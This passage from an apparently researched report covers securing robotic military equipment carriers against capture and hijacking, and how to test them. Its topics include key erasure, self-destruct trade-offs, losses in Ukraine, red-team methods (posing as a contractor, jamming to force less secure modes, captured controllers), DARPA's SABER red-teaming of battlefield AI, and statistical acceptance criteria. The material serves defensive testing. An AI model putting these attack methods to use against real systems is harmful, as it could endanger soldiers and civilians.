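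A vehicle facing capture may not have time to erase all its data. Overwriting 500 gigabytes at 500 megabytes a second takes nearly 17 minutes. If the vehicle encrypts its storage, it can instead erase the key, which may be only 32 bytes long, in a fraction of a second. The data remain, but the enemy can't read them. This fails if another copy of the key exists, or if the key is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power and the enemy cuts the power before the vehicle erases the key. Designers can instead use memory that loses its contents without power, but then a soldier has to reload the key after every power failure.

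The enemy may also have recorded encrypted radio traffic for weeks before the capture. If the carrier used one key throughout, he can now read all of it. If the carrier agrees on a new key with the controller for each mission and then deletes it, old recordings stay unreadable.

The carrier also needs a rule for when to erase its keys. If it erased them whenever it lost its link, an enemy could disable it by jamming. It could instead erase them on an authenticated order, when someone opens its computer housing, or after a long period without contact. The time limit covers a capture in which jamming blocks the order. But the Bizon's evacuation near Pokrovsk took 12 hours, so a one-hour limit might have stranded a similar robot during a long break in communications. The squad leader should set the limit for each mission.

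### The case for and against self-destruction

Erasing data doesn't protect the vehicle or its load. An enemy can still take the ammunition, study the sensors, or repair and use the vehicle. An explosive charge could prevent all of this. Bates and Akram don't recommend self-destruction, but consider it viable if the enemy has clearly captured the vehicle or the vehicle is operating outside critical limits. They also warn that it creates a single point of failure, since the charge could be set off by mistake or by the enemy.

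If a self-destruct charge fired whenever the carrier left its permitted area, a spoofer who could otherwise only mislead the carrier could destroy it by falsifying its position. Even without an enemy, if charges fired wrongly once in 10,000 missions, Ukraine would have lost about three robots in October 2026, when it ran 31,398 missions, and some of those robots might have been carrying wounded soldiers.

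The charge is also dangerous to anyone near the vehicle, such as a mechanic, a child or a man who has just surrendered to it. A touch-sensitive trigger can't distinguish an enemy from the squad's own recovery party. The better public evidence from Ukraine is of soldiers going out to recover robots, so the danger to recovery parties is more than theoretical.

The case against an automatic explosive charge is stronger for an ordinary equipment carrier. The vehicle can erase its cryptographic keys automatically, since doing so by mistake would end the mission but kill no one. If the vehicle itself must not fall into enemy hands, an aerial drone crew can check who is nearby before destroying it. This takes longer than an automatic charge and may fail under jamming, so an army might still accept a small device that destroys only the memory chips inside their housing.

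### Losses and recoveries in Ukraine

**Enemy fire** causes most robot losses. The Modern War Institute reports that Russian drones cause most Ukrainian losses. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The first six robots sent for him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back. She also cites the head of the robot maker Tencore, who said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day. Another manufacturer, DevDroid, estimates that 10–15% of the robots it supplied were lost in battle, according to Newswav's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*. Units repaired many of these and returned them to service. Both companies sell robots, and their figures can't be compared directly because one is a single brigade's daily losses and the other is a share of the robots supplied.

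Mud stops robots without any enemy action. A commander told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's heavy black soil can clog a robot's running gear after rain. In the Kharkiv region, a robot called Gimli got stuck in an open field with a wounded soldier aboard, and a smaller robot, Ardal, pulled it out. The evacuation took more than six hours, according to UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that two friendly local people on bicycles hauled another robot free with a rope. Two enemy soldiers could also have pulled it out this way.

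**Mechanical failure** is harder to find in public accounts, although the same commander mentioned that long missions strain the machines. The cause of a breakdown is not always reported. In October 2026 a robot from Ukraine's 91st Anti-Tank Battalion was damaged and could no longer move. A soldier rode out on a larger robot, loaded the damaged one and brought it back, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV*. An operator drove the larger robot remotely, while jammers and interceptor drones protected the soldier, according to the Ukrainian news site Novyny.LIVE. Soldiers of the 25th Airborne Brigade also went into contested ground near Pokrovsk to retrieve disabled robots, according to Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots*.

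Loss of the link is the best-documented cause on the Russian side. WSFL-TV's *Elon Musk flipped a switch* reports that the Starlink cut-off of February 2026 stopped robots that relied on it, though this was the provider withdrawing its service rather than an electronic attack on the vehicles. According to Bidochko, Russia has also used dedicated systems since mid-2026 to jam the satellite frequencies that Starlink terminals need. She says this affects ground robots that depend on the service, but doesn't say how many have been lost.

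These categories overlap. If jamming stops a robot and a drone then destroys it, the unit may record only the drone strike. The public figures could therefore considerably understate the role of electronic attack. Armies should record both what first stopped each vehicle and what destroyed it.

Russia and Ukraine have probably both captured disabled robots, but there appears to be no detailed public account from 2025 or 2026 of what either side found in a captured robot's memory. There also appears to be no well-documented case of a crew destroying its own robot to prevent capture. Ukraine does deliberately blow up ground robots, but in the documented cases they were weapons driven into Russian positions. Public accounts may overrepresent recoveries, because a brigade has more reason to publish a video of a rescued robot than to announce that the enemy has taken one.

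## Testing the vehicle before it is used

When a carrier fails in combat, its unit often can't tell whether jamming, mud or a drone stopped it first. In a test, the army knows the cause because its own people carried out the attack, and they can repeat it with one condition changed and measure the difference.

### From design review to red team

The sequence below is based on reasoning and is not an official procedure. The cheapest tests come first, because a flaw costs little to fix before anyone has built the vehicle. Later tests are more realistic but allow fewer attempts. The last test uses a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

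| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Inputs that the vehicle trusts without a check, and rules that an enemy could exploit | Mistakes in the finished software and wiring |
| Simulation | The effects of rare or dangerous attacks, over thousands of runs | Anything the simulation's designers left out |
| Bench test | Whether the real radios and computers reject false, altered and old commands | Terrain, weather, vibration and distance |
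| Closed-range trial | How the whole vehicle moves, stops and recovers under attack | Surprise, because the operators know the schedule |
| Red team | Combinations of small weaknesses in the vehicle and the people around it | Methods that the team didn't think of or wasn't allowed to use |

Suppose a carrier accepts any controller of the right model for 30 seconds after a lost link returns. A design review can find this flaw if it is in the specification, especially if the reviewers examine the vehicle's decisions as Lennon and Childers did. A bench test is more likely to find it if the specification is sound and a programmer made the mistake. A closed-range trial can show whether an attacker can use a jammer to open the 30-second gap, and from how far away a second controller works. A red team might find that the workshop keeps its spare controllers in an unlocked van.

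Simulation is the safest way to try an attack that releases the brakes on a slope. Its results need checking on a real vehicle, because simulated and real results sometimes differed in the Norwegian THeMIS tests.

Mississippi State University is working on this problem with the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center and other partners. *Understanding And Preparing For Cyber Threats To Uncrewed Vehicle Systems*, from the university's Center for Advanced Vehicular Systems, describes a hybrid cyber range, a test environment that combines simulated and physical equipment. The researchers are using it to evaluate several sets of military driving software, detect attacks on sensors, and find clear ways to warn soldiers. Their planned products include a catalogue of vehicle components and their known weaknesses. The university's description gives no test results.

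The red team should attack the operators and maintenance staff as well as the vehicle. One member could pose as a contractor with an urgent update. Another could jam the link to see whether the operator switches to a less secure mode. The staff should know that an attack may come during the exercise, but not when or how. A safety officer needs a separate way to stop the vehicle, and the red team must not interfere with that method.

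### The Stryker Dragoon

The best-known official finding of this kind concerns a crewed vehicle, the Stryker Dragoon, an eight-wheeled armoured carrier with a 30 mm cannon that the US Army developed for a regiment in Europe. The Army tested its electronic security twice. In July 2017 testers looked for ways in with the programme's cooperation. In April 2018 a team played the attacker in an adversarial assessment during a mock battle at Hohenfels in Germany. *Stryker ICV-D*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), reports that adversaries could "degrade select capabilities" of the vehicle. Most of the weaknesses they exploited predated its new turret.

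Press reports disagreed about who these adversaries were. C4ISRNET's *Can the Army's Strykers be hacked?* (2019) stated that the weaknesses "were not simply revealed in testing". Trevithick (2020), in *Army Hires Company To Develop Cyber Defenses For Its Strykers*, considered Russian forces a strong possibility and American troops playing the enemy less likely. The test office's own report suggests the adversaries were a test team, since it lists two security tests and mentions no enemy attack, and "adversary" is the usual word for the attacking side in an adversarial assessment. The finding is therefore much better evidence of what a test team could do than of an attack by Russia.

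The public report doesn't disclose which functions failed, how badly they failed or how the attackers got in. The War Zone's *The U.S. Army's New Up-Gunned Stryker Armored Vehicles Have Been Hacked* notes that the location was also undisclosed. The test office told the Army to correct or mitigate the weaknesses and put further details in a classified report. The early test results nevertheless supported the decision to field the vehicle. Platoons with the Dragoon had completed 14 of 16 missions in the mock battle.

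DOT&E's *Stryker*, the office's report for fiscal year 2019, states that government testing also found cybersecurity vulnerabilities in a later version of the vehicle. It again recommends correcting them and supports fielding. In November 2020 the company Shift5 announced a $2.6 million Army contract to develop a prototype protection kit over about a year. Inside Defense reported that the Army had classified later results on how a missile-armed Stryker survived in a contested environment. For the newest 30 mm version, DOT&E's *Stryker Family of Vehicles (FoV)* refers readers to a November 2024 report with a classified annex. Outsiders can't tell whether the Army has fixed the original weaknesses.

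Keeping an unfixed flaw secret is reasonable, since publishing it would help an enemy. But a foreign army that buys a similar vehicle can't rely on the public summary and should ask for the classified results or run its own tests.

A company that builds a robotic equipment carrier by fitting driving software to an existing vehicle also inherits the faults in that vehicle's wiring and radios, so the army has to test the old parts as well as the new. The carrier has nobody aboard to work around a failed display or radio, as a Dragoon's crew may be able to do.

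### What American rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference. Testers must repeat cyber tests as the system develops, under realistic conditions and against "adaptive adversaries". The directive counts jamming, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of suppliers among the causes of failure, so a developer can't dismiss a successful deception as outside the scope of the test.

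However, the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, whether remotely driven or self-driving. An ordinary equipment carrier is therefore exempt, but it would be covered if a machine gun were mounted on it. This exemption makes sense for a policy meant to prevent unintended attacks, but an unarmed carrier can still crush a soldier or deliver the squad's ammunition to the enemy. An army could voluntarily apply the directive's testing rules to its carriers.

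Other rules cover more equipment. A Department of Defense manual sets procedures for realistic tests of how well defence systems survive the full range of threats. A software rule that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must review such code for security flaws before integrating it, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. On a ground vehicle, those functions would presumably include the brakes and the emergency stop.

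The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. In a letter a week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed rewrite could compress testing, and that foreign adversaries might then deliberately cause accidents with hastily fielded systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its early September deadline.

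The Pentagon is also changing how it chooses autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an official letter of 19 October 2026, which promises that the Pentagon will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to choose which systems it buys in quantity. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that, under these plans, one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. This could get useful equipment to soldiers sooner, but people who have to deploy a system on time may be reluctant to fail it in tests.

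Combat is also a poor test of resistance to hijacking, since a vehicle may avoid takeover only because no enemy has tried it. Exercises are more informative if the opposing side is allowed to attack the vehicle and its communications link. In *Adapting U.S. Army Acquisition to Ensure the Reliability and Safety* (Mobility Engineering, 2023), Army analysts warned that limited testing made the move to autonomous vehicles harder.

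### SABER and attacks on battlefield AI

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to fill the largest gap in this testing. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data. The programme will create a red team to attack autonomous ground and aerial systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to *SABER*.

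DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for prospective bidders, describes some of the test design. The targets are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and an aerial drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors and will combine specialists in cyber attacks with people who can make deceptive physical objects. DARPA will give the team different amounts of information about the target and compare the results. Keeping the vehicle's software secret would protect it from an attack that needs full access to that software, but not from one that works without any access.

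DARPA held a briefing for SABER bidders in March 2025. In February 2026, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, the latest public sign of progress. No results appear to be public, so although a buyer can use SABER's test design, the programme isn't yet evidence that any vehicle is secure.

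### Measurable criteria for acceptance

Directive 3000.09 makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for research that includes setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no figures. A buyer therefore has to write pass marks into the contract. The limits below are illustrative and would suit a slow carrier that works close to soldiers.

| Measure | How to count it | Illustrative limit |
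|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised commands accepted | Attempts after which the vehicle starts to obey, for each type of attack | None in 300 attempts |
| Time to detect | From the start of the attack to the operator's alert | 2 seconds or less in 95% of attacks |
| Safe stops | Emergency stops within 4 m at 10 km/h, with no restart until an authorised soldier orders it | 300 out of 300 |
| False alarms | Alarms while nobody is attacking | Fewer than one per eight hours of driving |
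| Time to recover | From the end of the attack until the squad has verified control, without a technician | Two minutes or less in 90% of attacks |
| Genuine commands obeyed | Authorised commands carried out during the same trials | At least 99% |

Testers should count the unauthorised commands the vehicle accepts and the false alarms it raises. They should also measure how well it does its assigned work, because a vehicle that never moved would score zero on both counts. They should mix genuine and false commands in an order that the vehicle's maker doesn't know.

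They should also film the vehicle from outside. A compromised computer might record that it rejected a command while the wheels were turning.

Average detection time can be misleading if it leaves out the attacks a detector misses. A detector that catches five of ten attacks after one second each has an average of one second, even though it missed half of them. A worse detector that catches only the easiest attack might have an even lower average. Testers should therefore count every missed attack as exceeding the time limit.

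The limit on false alarms determines how long the test has to last. If false alarms occur at random, the vehicle has to drive for 24 hours without one to show with 95% confidence that it averages fewer than one every eight hours. If it raises one during the test, the test has to last about 38 hours in total.

Tests of a carrier that obeys hand signals need to count the stop signals it misses separately from the commands it accepts from strangers. For any carrier, a stop caused by an attacker counts as a failure.

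### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers try to give a carrier an unauthorised command 300 times and it never obeys. The true acceptance rate may still be above zero. If the vehicle accepts a proportion *p* of such attempts and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptance is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

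*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If the carrier obeys no spoofed commands in 300 trials, the testers can be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than about 1% of such commands. When it obeys none, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper bound. The exact bound after 30 such trials is 9.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. If the carrier obeyed once in 300 trials, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

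An acceptance rate of 1% may not be safe, because an enemy can keep trying. The vehicle should therefore also limit repeated attempts, for example by alerting the operator after several rejected commands.

Trials are independent only if one result doesn't largely determine the next. Suppose testers make 30 attempts a day for ten days, with one vehicle and one set-up each day. If everything that matters stays the same within a day, they have effectively done ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. They should vary the vehicle, operator, distance, weather and ground between attempts, and restart the system so that a rejected command doesn't affect the next attempt.

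### Why an adaptive enemy weakens the result

The 1% bound applies only to the mixture of attacks that the testers tried. An enemy doesn't have to use the same mixture.

Suppose the 300 trials consist of 100 replayed commands, 100 altered commands and 100 attempts with a captured controller. The carrier rejects every replayed or altered command but accepts the captured controller 2% of the time. Its chance of passing the test is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. An enemy who discovers the weakness will use only captured controllers and succeed 2% of the time, twice the rate that the test seemed to rule out. With 300 trials of each attack, the carrier's chance of passing would fall to about 0.2%. The army can't run that many trials of every attack, so it should use its ranking of threats to choose which attacks to test this many times.

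Running more trials of known attacks doesn't show how a vehicle will respond to an attack that nobody included in the tests. A carrier could reject 3,000 false radio messages and still accept commands from the first person who plugs a device into its maintenance port.

An enemy also learns from his failures, and can practise on a captured vehicle for weeks before attacking at night or in mud, when the sensors are least reliable. In Xie and colleagues' work on tracking drones, one defence caught most ordinary attacks but missed nearly all of those designed to evade it. Testing it only against ordinary attacks would have greatly overstated its value.

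The army should give the red team design documents, a vehicle to practise on and enough time to change its methods. It should record how many people, days and pieces of equipment the team needed for its first success, then fix the weakness and let the team try again. These records give the army some idea of what an enemy would need, but not how likely an attack is. If the team fails, the army learns only that this team failed with the time and access it had.

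### When to test again

Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a weapon system changes after its initial operational test. Testers have to check that new software hasn't weakened critical safety features, and they may have to test the whole system again if the ways it moves between operating states have changed. An example would be a carrier that can now switch automatically from radio control to follow mode. The directive also calls for monitoring to identify when a new environment requires more tests. These requirements would also suit unarmed carriers.

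An army should retest a carrier after any of these events:

- **A software update.** This includes a retrained recognition model, even if the rest of the program is the same.
- **New hardware.** A different radio, sensor or brake controller can introduce a new way in or change the vehicle's timing.
- **A new place or season.** A carrier that passed on dry grass may behave differently in snow or deep mud.
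- **A captured vehicle or controller.** The enemy can now practise on real equipment.
- **A newly published flaw or enemy method.** The original trials probably didn't include it.

The army does not need to repeat the full sequence of tests after every change. A machine that makes one bench attempt every 20 seconds can complete 300 in 100 minutes, so the army can repeat the bench test on every software version before installing it in a vehicle. On a closed range, 300 attempts at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours. The army could reserve range trials for changes to the radio, sensors, brakes or terrain, and bring back the red team once a year and after any vehicle is captured.
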